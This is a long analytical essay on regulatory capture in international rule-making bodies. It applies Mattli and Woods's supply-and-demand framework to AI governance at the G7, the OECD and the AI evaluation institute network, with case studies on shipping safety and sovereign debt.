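# Demand-side and supply-side conditions for capture in global regulatory institutions

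## Regulatory capture and the bodies that write international AI rules

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms control rule-making, so that the rules benefit them and harm the public. Scholars have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in national agencies that oversee industries such as railways, airlines and broadcasting. In 2009 the political scientists Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, examined capture at the international level, where they thought it was easiest. They traced it to two sets of conditions, one in the society that wants rules and one in the institution that writes them, which combine to produce four possible outcomes. They call the opposite of capture common interest regulation, meaning rules that serve broad public purposes.

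Governments are writing international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work happens in the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a young network of government institutes that test AI models. The companies with the most at stake are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also know more about those models than any government does, which is one reason to ask whose interests the rules will serve.

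### Two theories of regulation

For decades, airlines in the United States needed permission from a government board, the Civil Aeronautics Board, to open a new route.

According to the public interest theory, such a board exists because markets sometimes fail people. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, and an airline in a price war may skimp on maintenance or stop flying to small towns. So the legislature creates a board to admit only competent carriers and keep the service steady. Fares may be somewhat higher as a result, but passengers get safer and more reliable service in return. If the board does its job badly, the likely explanation is error or a shortage of staff, and the remedy is to improve the board.

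The capture theory starts with the airlines' incentives. Keeping a rival off a route may be worth millions a year to the airline that already flies it, but it costs each passenger only a few dollars a ticket, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. So only the airlines turn up at the board's hearings, and in time the board comes to protect established airlines from competition. The economist George Stigler gave this theory its classic form in 1971. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) recounts his argument that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Stigler and many who followed him concluded that the public would be better off without the board.

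Carpenter and Moss think that even a sound diagnosis of capture does not settle whether to abolish the regulator, because capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry pressure reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would gain from scrapping the rules, or from replacing both the policy and the agency. The case studies in their volume, mostly of American agencies, found many checks on industry influence and no complete capture.

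### Influence, capture and the conditions for capture

Suppose an airline shows the board that a proposed inspection schedule would ground half its fleet without making anyone safer, and the board changes the schedule. The airline has influenced a rule, but passengers are no worse off, and may be better off because the airline knew something the board did not. This kind of industry influence is a normal part of making rules, and a regulator who refused to hear any of it would write bad rules.

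Capture is a much stronger charge. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do the following:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
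- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high bar for proving capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting it. In 1975, a Justice Department official told Congress that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they oversaw. But even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

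Veale, Matus and Gorwa (2023), in *AI and Global Governance*, urge everyone who studies AI rules to keep asking who benefits. That question is a good starting point, but its answer is not enough to show capture, because nearly every rule makes somebody richer, whether or not they had anything to do with it. For example, a large airline may profit from a safety standard that its smaller rivals can barely afford, and the standard may still be a good one.

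Some conditions make capture more likely. The board might meet behind closed doors, for example, or depend on the airlines for all its data. Such conditions can persist for years without any capture, and people often mistake them for capture itself. A famous example is an 1892 letter to a railway president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised against seeking to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission because the older it grew, the more it would see things the railways' way. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, by someone with a possible interest in the matter, and is not evidence of what the commissioners went on to do.

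Claims of capture in AI need the same care. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, chief executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined a working session with the leaders. This was a first, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Their attendance shows that the companies had access, but not whether they changed anything the leaders later agreed to or whether the public lost by it.

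### How global regulation differs

Most international rules on AI are soft law, meaning voluntary codes, standards and principles with no legal force of their own. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists ethics recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7 and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and many similar documents. It lists few binding texts, mainly the European Union's legislation and a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted in 2024.

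Global regulation also tends to be divided among institutions. Regulation has five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. In a national system, one agency may handle most of them under a single statute, with a legislature above it and courts to hear complaints. At the global level, a different body may handle each stage, and some may not happen at all.

The G7's main AI project, the Hiroshima AI Process, illustrates this. It began in 2023, when Japan put the conduct of AI developers on the group's agenda. The member governments negotiated guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that both drew on the OECD's earlier principles. Implementation is up to the companies, and monitoring relies on an OECD-supported framework through which they report their own practices. At a meeting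 in Paris in May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) praised a revised version of the framework. They also promised talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, with participants including the OECD and members of the institute network. No one involved enforces any of these commitments, and enforcement would require a national government willing to write the code into law.

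Capture can therefore happen out of public view. Negotiators could publicly agree on a demanding code but leave the monitoring so loose that no company has to change what it does.

Kerry and colleagues argue that many overlapping forums are more resilient than a single world regulator, much as internet traffic finds another route when one link fails. But having more forums makes it harder for firms to capture all of them and easier to capture at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that firms have a 30% chance of capturing each of three forums, and that the chances are independent. The probability that they capture all three is 0.3³, or just under 3%, while the probability that they capture at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The second figure is a concern if the captured forum writes the text that governments copy. Independence is also an optimistic assumption. Only a few companies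 can build frontier models, and if all the forums learn about AI from those companies, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### The G7, the OECD and the institute network

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part but never holds the presidency. Six of the countries first met in 1975, and Canada joined a year later. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*, the group has no treaty, permanent staff or secretariat, so the country in the chair does much to shape each year's work. On AI, the G7 produces leaders' statements, the Hiroshima documents, and plans such as the AI Adoption Roadmap, which its leaders issued under Canada's presidency in 2025. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the heads of government asked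 their finance ministers and central bank governors to work on frontier models. These statements, plans and requests bind the governments only politically and do not bind companies.

The OECD is more firmly established. It dates from 1961, rests on a treaty, and has a permanent staff and a governing council of ambassadors. It has 38 member countries, and the European Commission takes part in its work without a vote. Its central text on AI is the 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the OECD AI Principles. The council revised it in 2024. A recommendation has no legal force, but JD Supra describes it as a political commitment that signatory governments are expected to try to meet. Non-members can also sign up, as Brazil and Singapore have. In February 2026 the OECD added non-binding guidance for companies on responsible AI. Every member, 17 other governments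 and the European Union back it, according to AlgeriaTech.

The youngest of the three is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institute network). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The network completed its first best practice guidance in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance as advice to third-party evaluators,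 the outside organisations that test AI models. It covers topics such as choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, and getting a model to show the most it can do. No evaluator has to follow it, and no developer has to submit to a test. But a law that restricts models above some level of danger can work only as well as the method for measuring danger, which the network's members are working on.

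### Is a voluntary text worth capturing?

One objection is that if the texts bind nobody, a company can ignore any it dislikes and has little reason to capture the advisory body that writes them.

Advice from international bodies can become law. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both build on the OECD's definition of an AI system, as Spokes.wiki's unsigned reference page *OECD AI Principles* notes and a comparison of the definitions can confirm. The definition matters a lot to companies because it determines which products the law covers. A firm that managed to narrow the OECD's wording would have had a fair chance of narrowing the later laws too, with much less effort than lobbying each legislature. This is a reason to care who shapes the OECD's wording, but it isn't evidence that any firm distorted it.

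Broader figures on uptake are weaker evidence of the OECD's influence. An implementation report published by the Austrian Federal Chancellery counts 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024 and presents them as a sign of the principles' continued relevance. But the 46 adhering governments and the European Union reported 850 of them, and many of those governments would have had an AI strategy without the OECD. The report also notes that several jurisdictions refer explicitly to the OECD's principles or draw on them, which is better evidence of influence than the total.

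The other answer is that the firms may want a weak rule. Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe a different pattern, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules made or applied less strictly than the public interest would recommend. They think most complaints about capture in recent decades have been of this type. It seems to be the main worry about AI as well. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 policy experts about the United States, who were chiefly concerned that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. Olney argued in 1892 that a commission whose supervision was almost entirely nominal would satisfy the popular demand for supervision, and so shield the railways from harsher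 laws. A voluntary code could do the same for AI companies, if governments can point to it whenever voters ask for something stronger.

A weak G7 text on AI is, on its own, little evidence of capture. Seven governments that must all agree will often produce a bland text without any help from industry. To show capture, one needs a standard against which the text is weak. For a national agency, there is usually a statute, and one can compare what the legislature intended with what the agency did. The G7's AI texts have no statute behind them, so they can only be compared with an account of what the public interest would have recommended, and people will disagree about that. Intent is even harder to show, because diplomats negotiate in private. For bodies like the G7, it is much easier to find out whether the conditions for capture are present than whether capture has taken place.

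## The two-condition account of Mattli and Woods

Mattli and Woods wanted to explain why some new international rules serve broad purposes while others serve a few firms. Their explanation rests on supply and demand. Supply is the openness, fair procedure and accountability that the rule-making institution offers. Demand is the pressure from society for better rules. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, interprets them as claiming that regulatory change in the common interest is possible only when both are in place.

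Suppose an international committee sets the safety standard for car tyres. The current standard is lax. Most tyre makers like it because it is cheap to meet, but every year some drivers die in blowouts that better tyres would have prevented.

### Supply

Extensive supply means an open forum with due process, several points where outsiders can take part, and some form of oversight. Limited supply means an exclusive, closed and secretive forum. A tyre committee with extensive supply would publish its drafts, take comments from anyone, explain in writing why it rejected them, and be subject to outside oversight. One with limited supply would meet in private with engineers from the five largest manufacturers and then announce the result.

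A closed forum favours the firms even if every official in it is honest. Officials hear only from the participants, and outsiders cannot correct what they are told. A manufacturer can also ask in private for an exemption that it would be embarrassed to defend in public. Tok (2012), in *Book Review*, reads Mattli and Woods as holding that global regulation-setting is exclusionary by nature and favours narrow interests. On that reading, limited supply is the normal starting point, and people have to build open forums.

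Supply also covers the stages after drafting. The tyre committee might consult widely on its standard and then leave the testing to a laboratory that the manufacturers own. The forum would seem open to anyone who looked only at the drafting.

### Demand

Demand has three parts: information, interests and ideas.

People harmed by the current rules need to know both how the rules harm them and what is on the international regulatory agenda. A family that loses someone in a blowout may put it down to bad luck until a researcher compares crash records and finds that one type of tyre fails far more often than others. A motoring association could know about the blowouts and still not hear that the international committee is revising its tyre standard this spring. Large firms tend to have both kinds of information because they are better organised or know the regulators personally. As Lall restates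 the argument, firms with a monopoly on information have little trouble getting the outcome they want. Lall also criticises the framework for ignoring timing, and therefore the advantage of arriving first.

Regulators may also lack information. In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, Berman argues that they don't have the expertise to write standards that are increasingly complex and change quickly, so they turn to the industry that does. Berman thinks this has clear benefits as well as a risk of capture.

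Informed people still have to organise. This is hard for drivers because there are millions of them and each has a small stake, as was true of airline passengers under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Mattli and Woods think such groups need entrepreneurs, meaning public or private actors who supply technical expertise, money and an organisation to work through. A transport minister, a charity or a company could do this. Companies are useful allies because they can pay for the work and understand the technical argument. Some also have their own reasons to want better rules, because they lose money under the present ones. A manufacturer that already makes a safer, more expensive tyre loses sales to its rivals while the standard is lax. Blowouts cost a haulage company money by wrecking lorries and delaying deliveries.

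Companies that help reformers can also steer the reform to their own advantage. The maker of the safer tyre, for example, might push for a standard written around its own patent, which would replace one captured rule with another. Neither a company's support for a reform nor industry opposition to it shows that the reform serves the public.

The remaining part is a shared idea of what to do instead. If bereaved families want a ban on old tyres, hauliers want a high-speed test, and ministers want clearer labels, the committee can leave its standard unchanged and truthfully report that its critics disagree. A coalition of very different groups needs a proposal that all of them can support and that is specific enough for a committee to adopt.

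### The four outcomes

Two levels of supply and two levels of demand give four combinations.

| | Weak or narrow demand | Broad demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited supply** | Sustained capture | Concessions won by protest and shaming |
| **Extensive supply** | De facto capture | Common interest regulation |

Sustained capture is stable because the closed forum helps keep demand weak. The tyre committee meets the manufacturers in private and keeps the lax standard. Drivers do not learn that anyone considered a better one, so they do not complain, and the officials have no reason to open the meetings.

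Now suppose a school bus crashes after a blowout and the news covers it for weeks. Parents cannot get into the committee's meetings, but they can embarrass ministers and boycott brands. The committee may respond with a stricter standard for buses. This gain is real but likely to be narrow, because the public has influence only from outside and only while it is angry. A year later, the committee settles the details of the test with the manufacturers' engineers present and the parents still excluded.

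De facto capture can occur in a forum with excellent procedures. The committee might publish a draft, invite comments and receive forty, thirty-six of them from the tyre industry. Drivers are free to comment, but they do not know about the draft or cannot spare someone to read 200 pages on rubber compounds. Equal rules of access do little to correct this. *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International Organizations* describes accredited trade bodies, such as the World Coal Association, working on equal terms with public interest groups such as the Sierra Club. The side that can afford to send people to every meeting gains more from the same access.

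Common interest regulation needs people who will use an open forum and know what they want from it. Motoring groups and hauliers bring crash data and an agreed test. The procedure obliges the committee to answer them, and an outside reviewer can ask why if it does not. The manufacturers also take part and may win some arguments, but they do not control the result.

The table simplifies, because supply and demand both come in degrees, and Mattli and Woods's terms do not fix the point at which demand becomes broad. Given Lall's wording, the bottom right-hand cell is also safer to read as a possibility than as a prediction, since a well-informed coalition in an open forum can still lose or be wrong about the issue.

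### Shipping safety after the *Torrey Canyon*

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with which neither the owner nor the ship has any other connection. That country, the flag state, has the main responsibility for the ship's safety. It also earns registration fees, and an owner who dislikes its inspections can register the ship elsewhere, so it has a reason to be lenient. The book's chapter on shipping, *Racing to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows 2009), addresses the rise in standards despite this incentive. Shipping safety rules have changed dramatically since the 1970s, as Bazin (2010) notes in a review of the book.

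On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall. Rares, in *Ships that changed the law*, calls it the world's first major oil tanker disaster. At that time, a hotel owner seeking compensation for oil on the beach had to establish jurisdiction over whoever was responsible and then find a cause of action that fitted. Even then, the shipowner could limit the amount payable. In effect, people ashore were bearing much of the risk of badly run tankers. Governments responded in 1969 with an international convention on civil liability for oil pollution. The trade publication Marine Link also connects the spill with the later convention on preventing pollution from ships.

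All three parts of demand were present. The spill supplied information, because people could see the oil on beaches without needing the industry's data. The affected interests had unusually strong entrepreneurs in the governments of oil-damaged coasts, which had clean-up bills, lawyers and seats at the negotiations. The 1969 convention also rested on an idea that was easy to agree on. With few exceptions, the shipowner pays for the damage without proof of fault, and owners of large tankers must carry insurance to cover it.

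On the supply side, the forum was the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, which had a different name in 1967. Any maritime state can join, so the coastal states could make their case as members. Tan (2005) examines how maritime states, shipowners, cargo owners, oil companies and environmental groups tried to influence the organisation's treaties. With so many interests involved, some of them opposed to each other, no single industry could easily dominate the organisation.

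Later disasters led to further rules. The *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, and in 1982 a group of European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships systematically in their ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States required new tankers in its waters to have double hulls, and the IMO adopted a similar requirement. Port inspections could make it expensive to register a tanker under a flag with a poor record, because a detained tanker earns nothing. The inspections also moved part of the enforcement from flag states, which had a reason to be lenient, to countries with coasts to protect. An open forum for drafting treaties had not been enough while enforcement stayed with flag states.

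The case supports the framework, but the evidence is biased. Marine Link's list of famous accidents includes only those that helped to bring about international agreements, so it cannot show how often a disaster leads to reform. Oil spills are also unusually likely to create demand for reform, since they are sudden and easy to photograph, and everyone can name the ship. A weak financial rule may do as much harm without causing a visible event.

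### The voluntary principles for sovereign debt

When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can impose a settlement on all its lenders, but no such court exists for governments. Eric Helleiner's chapter in the book covers attempts in the early 2000s to fill this gap, and *Governing Sovereign Bankruptcy* (Brooks 2019) gives a detailed history of them.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a series of very large rescue loans in the 1990s. Critics on the left and right objected to using taxpayers' money to repay private lenders. In November 2001 Anne Krueger, the IMF's deputy managing director, proposed a treaty-based mechanism for restructuring government debt. Its early versions would have allowed a government in trouble to suspend payments, protected it from lawsuits during negotiations, and let a qualified majority of creditors bind the rest to a deal. The major European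 governments supported the plan, provided the IMF also adopted firm limits on its lending.

Both private creditors and many of the debtor governments opposed the plan. The creditors expected more restructurings, a larger share of the losses, and less scope to sue. The governments, including large borrowers such as Mexico and Brazil, feared that lenders would charge them more. The US Treasury objected less to the plan's content than to putting it into international law.

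The Treasury instead promoted collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders, typically 75%, change a bond's payment terms for everyone. At the time, bonds issued under New York law required unanimous consent, so one creditor could block a change that all the others wanted. Creditors at first disliked this proposal too, but a coalition of financial industry associations eventually endorsed its own model clauses. In March 2003 Mexico issued bonds with the new clauses. Its borrowing costs did not rise, other emerging economies copied it, and discussion of the treaty ended.

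Meanwhile, creditors and debtor governments were working on a voluntary code, which they hoped would win support as part of a less radical approach. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), the financial industry's global association, led the work and published the *Principles for Stable Capital Flows and Fair Debt Restructuring in Emerging Markets* in 2004. The main elements of the code are information sharing, close dialogue between debtors and creditors, good faith during a restructuring, and equal treatment of creditors. Several emerging-market governments endorsed it, as did the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20.

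Citizens of the indebted countries, who pay for a debt crisis through taxes and spending cuts, had no comparable part in writing it. Campaigners did have a proposal, the Jubilee Framework, which Pettifor (2003) set out in *Resolving International Debt Crises Fairly* and which was modelled on American law on bankrupt cities. Pettifor called for a process that was open, transparent and accountable to citizens and taxpayers, and contrasted it with the proposals from the IMF and private creditors.

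Oversight of the code also stayed close to the parties. According to the Institute of International Finance's (IIF) *New Framework*, the code's guardian is a Group of Trustees made up of current and former leaders in global finance, who meet once a year to review progress. The trustees oversee a consultative group that includes senior officials, bankers, investors and debt experts, according to the IIF's *Group of Trustees of the Principles Underscore the Importance of Public Private*.

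The case does not fit into one cell. Supply was limited, at least for the code. Demand is harder to classify. Many people were angry about bailouts, but they divided their support among a treaty, contract clauses and the Jubilee plan. The debtors, whom one might expect to lead a campaign for debt relief, sided with their lenders against the treaty. The clauses look like a concession, since creditors accepted them while the treaty was still possible, but the pressure for them came mainly from finance ministries and hardly at all from protest. The code is closer to the cell for sustained capture, since the people it governs wrote it and outsiders took little interest in it.

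Whether the public lost by the code is a separate question. In *Transnational governance in global finance*, a European Central Bank occasional paper, Ritter argues that the code was effective even though it was voluntary. Ritter cites the growing number of debtors and creditors that had adopted the recommendations, and partly credits later changes that made the code more precise and delegated more tasks. Adoption is decent evidence that the code suited the parties but weaker evidence that taxpayers gained, and Ritter was writing before the hardest tests. In 2012 Greece restructured about €200 billion of bonds and still got too little relief, and a New York court then gave a major victory to creditors who had refused to settle with Argentina. Brooks concludes that these cases ended any illusion that the earlier reforms were sufficient. Officials are still working on the problem, and the IMF's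 *6th GSDR Cochairs Progress Report* (2026) includes plans to explore better coordination for countries that are not eligible for the Common Framework, the G20's scheme for poorer debtors.

Disappointing results do not prove capture either. Brooks attributes much of what happened instead to powerful states' reluctance to accept binding international law on debt, whatever the banks want. The American objection to the treaty fits that explanation well. Creditors and the US Treasury both preferred something weaker than the treaty, so one cannot tell from the outcome alone whose preference mattered.

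### Criticisms of the framework

Bazin mainly criticises Mattli and Woods for saying too little about what an institution is. Bazin cites the sociologist W. Richard Scott, for whom formal regulation is only one of three pillars of an institution, alongside norms and the understandings that people take for granted. Two tyre committees could have identical rules of procedure, but the staff of one might read every comment with care while the staff of the other regard the manufacturers as experts and everyone else as lobbyists. Both committees would count as extensive supply, though they would probably produce different standards.

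This criticism is fair, especially for bodies like the G7, which run largely on custom. The framework is still usable, but a forum's written rules are only the start of the evidence on supply, and what its members and staff do with outsiders' contributions matters more.

A more serious worry is that people may infer the conditions from the outcome, concluding that demand must have been broad if a good rule emerges and that the public must not have been paying attention if a bad one does. Used that way, the framework would fit any case and so could not explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. People do reason this way about capture itself. Carpenter and Moss quote a columnist who wrote after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 that regulation had "obviously" failed and called it a striking example of capture, although a regulator can fail without being captured. *What Is Regulatory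 Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume in the New Rambler Review, repeats their complaint that most people who allege capture make no effort to establish it rigorously.

The case studies do not fully remove the worry. Joel Campbell, reviewing Mattli and Woods for *International Affairs*, praised the way every chapter refers back to the opening framework. This makes the book coherent, but contributors who describe a case in a theory's own terms are illustrating the theory more than testing it. A better test would use evidence from before the outcome, which often exists. In the debt case, statements by governments' representatives to the IMF's board in September 2002 record what they wanted while the result was still open.

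The definition of the public interest also risks circularity. Lall quotes a passage in which Mattli and Woods describe regulation as in the public interest if everyone likely to be affected had a voice in forming it. This is close to the proceduralist view, which identifies the public interest with fair procedure. If this were the whole test, the link between open forums and common interest regulation would be true partly by definition. To avoid this, the forum can be judged by its procedures and the rule by its effects, such as oil spilled or drivers killed.

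### From the framework to four scores

The framework can be summarised as four conditions that favour capture: low salience, scarce outside information, closed access and weak oversight. Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue, forum or rule, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper has made it central to the study of business power. Salience and outside information are proxies for demand, while access and oversight are proxies for supply.

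This version omits interests and ideas because whether anyone has organised a coalition around a workable proposal depends mostly on the issue, so including them would do little to distinguish one AI forum from another. But the debt case shows that the omission matters. Bailouts were a prominent public issue in 2001 and critics had published alternatives, yet no broad coalition formed around any of them. A forum could do well on all four conditions and still write rules that favour the industry because nobody else had agreed on what to ask for.

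The table lists signs an observer can look for. Lall used several of the signs for access and oversight to assess a committee of banking regulators.

| Condition | Signs that it is present | Signs that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Only the trade press covers the forum or rule; legislators do not ask about it | General news outlets cover the rule itself; political parties take positions on it |
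| Scarce outside information | The regulated firms supply most of the data, and outsiders cannot check it; outsiders learn of the agenda late | Officials, academics or independent testers gather their own data and can publish it; the forum announces its plans early |
| Closed access | The forum meets in private and keeps no public record of who attended or what they discussed; affected countries and groups have no seat | The forum publishes drafts, takes comments from anyone and replies to them; affected countries and groups can take part |
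| Weak oversight | No outside body can question the officials or review their results | A legislature, court or independent reviewer checks the rule against its aims and can demand changes |

Each condition then gets one of three scores, of which *met* is the worst because these are conditions for capture. A condition is *met* if the evidence mostly matches the middle column, *partly met* if the evidence is mixed or the forum has a safeguard that hardly anyone uses, and *not met* if the right-hand column describes what happens in practice.

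The scores depend on judgement, but a few guidelines make them easier to check. The content of the finished rule should not count as evidence for a score, or the scoring would repeat the mistake of inferring conditions from outcomes. Salience should be scored for the specific forum or rule, because drivers may care a great deal about blowouts and have never heard of the tyre committee. The four scores should not be added together, since two very different forums might have the same total. A forum with open access and almost no outside information is a candidate for de facto capture, while a closed forum that newspapers watch closely is more likely to make concessions.

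The debt principles can serve as a test case. The condition of low salience is met, since even Ritter, who admires the code, mentions its low profile. Scarce outside information is partly met, because campaigners knew enough to write a detailed rival plan, but creditors and finance ministries were much closer to the negotiations. Closed access is met, because the code came from representatives of the lenders and borrowers. Weak oversight is partly met, because the code is reviewed annually, but by senior financiers. Someone who gave more weight to the debtor governments' duty to their own citizens might reasonably rate closed access as only partly met.

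## Two rival accounts: open procedure is enough, and expert networks do better

Mattli and Woods think that a regulator will serve the public only if its forum is open and people outside the industry press for better rules. Many lawyers put more trust in the open forum itself, and expect rules to improve if everyone affected can see a draft, object to it and get an answer, even when few people are paying attention. Other scholars prefer small networks of officials and experts, who can act quickly and are harder for lobbyists to reach. The two camps would therefore disagree about how readily a closed committee should open its proceedings.

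### Open procedure as a remedy

In many countries, an agency that wants to issue a rule must publish a draft, take comments, give reasons for the final version, and defend it in court if someone sues. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) observed that some international bodies had started to adopt similar procedures, and they named the developing field global administrative law. It consists of the mechanisms, principles and shared understandings that affect how accountable global regulators are, in particular by holding them to standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and by providing effective review. The field covers rules and decisions that are neither treaties nor settlements of disputes between states, such as a tyre standard from an international committee.

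These lawyers were responding to a loss of oversight. When governments move a decision from a national agency to an international committee, the courts and parliaments that used to check it often no longer can. Kingsbury and Stewart (2008) write in *Legitimacy and Accountability in Global Regulatory Governance* that this shift has outpaced the older legal means of keeping regulators responsive to the people they affect.

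Stewart (2014) explains in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* that the procedures work best together. Suppose the tyre committee adopts all of them. Drivers then gain some influence even without a vote. A motoring association can learn from the committee's notice that a revision is under way, and from its published papers which crash data it is using. The association can then send in data on blowouts that the manufacturers left out. Because the committee has to give reasons, it cannot quietly ignore the new data. An independent tribunal, if one can review the standard, may overturn it when the committee's answer is poor.

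In its strict form, proceduralism holds that a rule is in the public interest if everyone it affects had a voice in making it. This view is attractive because no world legislature exists to settle how much money tyre safety is worth, and people in rich and poor countries may reasonably disagree about the answer but might still agree on a fair way to decide. Stewart discusses a precursor of the idea, the Roman law maxim that all those affected should be heard and agree, and finds it hard to apply to specialised global regulators. Their decisions affect too many people, and some harms are inherent in their work. For example, a trade body that opens markets will ruin some firms, and Stewart thinks it may legitimately disregard that harm.

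Stewart therefore treats procedure mainly as a way to get rules that give due weight to the interests at stake. This modest version avoids the circularity of the strict one because, under it, a fair process can still produce a bad rule.

### Stewart on disregard

Stewart uses "disregard" to mean that global regulators neglect weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals and give more weight to powerful states and well-organised economic interests. A regulator disregards the weaker groups and individuals when it does not find out how a decision will affect them, gives them no chance to comment, or does not address them when it explains the decision. The substantive part of disregard is the unjustified harm that follows.

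This is a broader complaint than capture, which on Carpenter and Moss's definition requires an industry to act on purpose. One of Stewart's examples is the cholera that United Nations peacekeepers brought to Haiti through poor sanitation. It killed about 8,000 people and the UN denied compensation, all of which could have happened without lobbying. Disregard can also take the form of missing rules. International regimes that promote trade and investment are strong, while those that protect health and the environment are weak. Someone who looked for capture only in existing rules would miss this difference.

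Stewart gives several causes. Officials with a narrow mission come to overlook everyone outside it. Moving decisions abroad strengthens governments against their own legislatures and courts, which sometimes protect weaker groups. Stewart also draws on Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that dividing regulation among many bodies stops developing countries from joining forces across issues.

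The neglected groups could press for tighter national control of global regulators, resist a rule when national agencies come to apply it, or found their own body, as campaigners did for sustainable forestry. Stewart concentrates on a fourth strategy, changing how existing bodies make decisions. Seats and votes would help most, but powerful members rarely share them. The usual means of holding a regulator to account belong to its members and funders. Courts and tribunals could help outsiders, but few can review global rules. That leaves transparency, a right to comment without a vote, and published reasons for decisions. Stewart suggests that these three practices might amount to a system of administrative law even without court review, and concedes that many administrative lawyers will find this heretical. Stewart looks to other regulators and governments to take the place of a judge, since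 they can decline to adopt a rule made through a poor process.

### How well the procedures work

The World Bank Inspection Panel is good evidence for the proceduralists. People harmed by a Bank project can complain to the panel, which can report and recommend but cannot stop the project. Even so, Stewart cites research finding that in over half of the cases before the panel, the release of information by itself affected what the Bank did. But Kingsbury and colleagues point out that complainants can allege only that the Bank broke its own policies. If a policy favoured construction firms over villagers, the panel would be holding the Bank to the wrong rule.

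Litigation has also produced results. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent were on a UN list of people whose assets governments must freeze, and they challenged the European rules that implemented it. Soon afterwards, according to Kingsbury and colleagues, the Security Council's sanctions committee removed two of them and set up a procedure for others to request removal. Those requests had to go through a government.

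Both examples involve people with a great deal to lose, such as a home or a bank account, who had every reason to use any procedure they could find. The typical capture problem involves a rule that costs each of several million people a small amount, and open procedure has a worse record in such cases. In 2005 Kingsbury and colleagues called the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, a model because it posted drafts online, invited comments and gave reasons. In 2014 Stewart acknowledged that large banks had sent most of the comments and that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had not taken a substantial part. The same organisations had put enormous resources into opposing genetically modified food.

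Stewart replies that marginalised groups are generally better off with these procedures than with informal dealings among the powerful, even if the powerful use the procedures more. That is probably right, but it compares an open forum with a closed one, so it does not show that an open forum is enough.

A better reply from proceduralists is that access can create demand. A published draft gives campaigners something to campaign about, and journalists can use their comments to judge whether the regulator listened. If this happens often, supply and demand are less separate than the table of four outcomes suggests, and a reformer who can change only the procedures should start there. The effect still depends on someone noticing the draft. Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law, has similarly argued that a right to see European Union documents is of little use to people who do not know what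 is happening, because they cannot tell which ones to request.

### The case for expert networks

The best-known defence of expert networks, Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004), describes regulators, judges and legislators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts, often without a treaty. Governments increasingly favour informal arrangements. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 since, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340.

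Networks appeal partly for practical reasons. Companies and criminals operate across borders, and Slaughter thinks networks let officials keep up with them and build trust with each other. Members also bring technical knowledge that diplomats lack. If the tyre committee consists of vehicle engineers from twelve transport ministries, they can discuss heat build-up in rubber without a briefing.

Insulation from lobbying is the more controversial advantage. Suppose the engineers are considering a high-speed test that one manufacturer's cheapest tyre would fail. If they publish the draft, the manufacturer will ask its government to block the test. If they finish the work in private, ministers receive a complete standard with the technical case already made, and the manufacturer has less time to organise. Slaughter warns that transparency can make a network more accessible to sectoral pressure.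 Stewart, who favours open procedure, accepts that opening deliberations at the World Trade Organization may alert protectionist interests and mobilise them against a deal.

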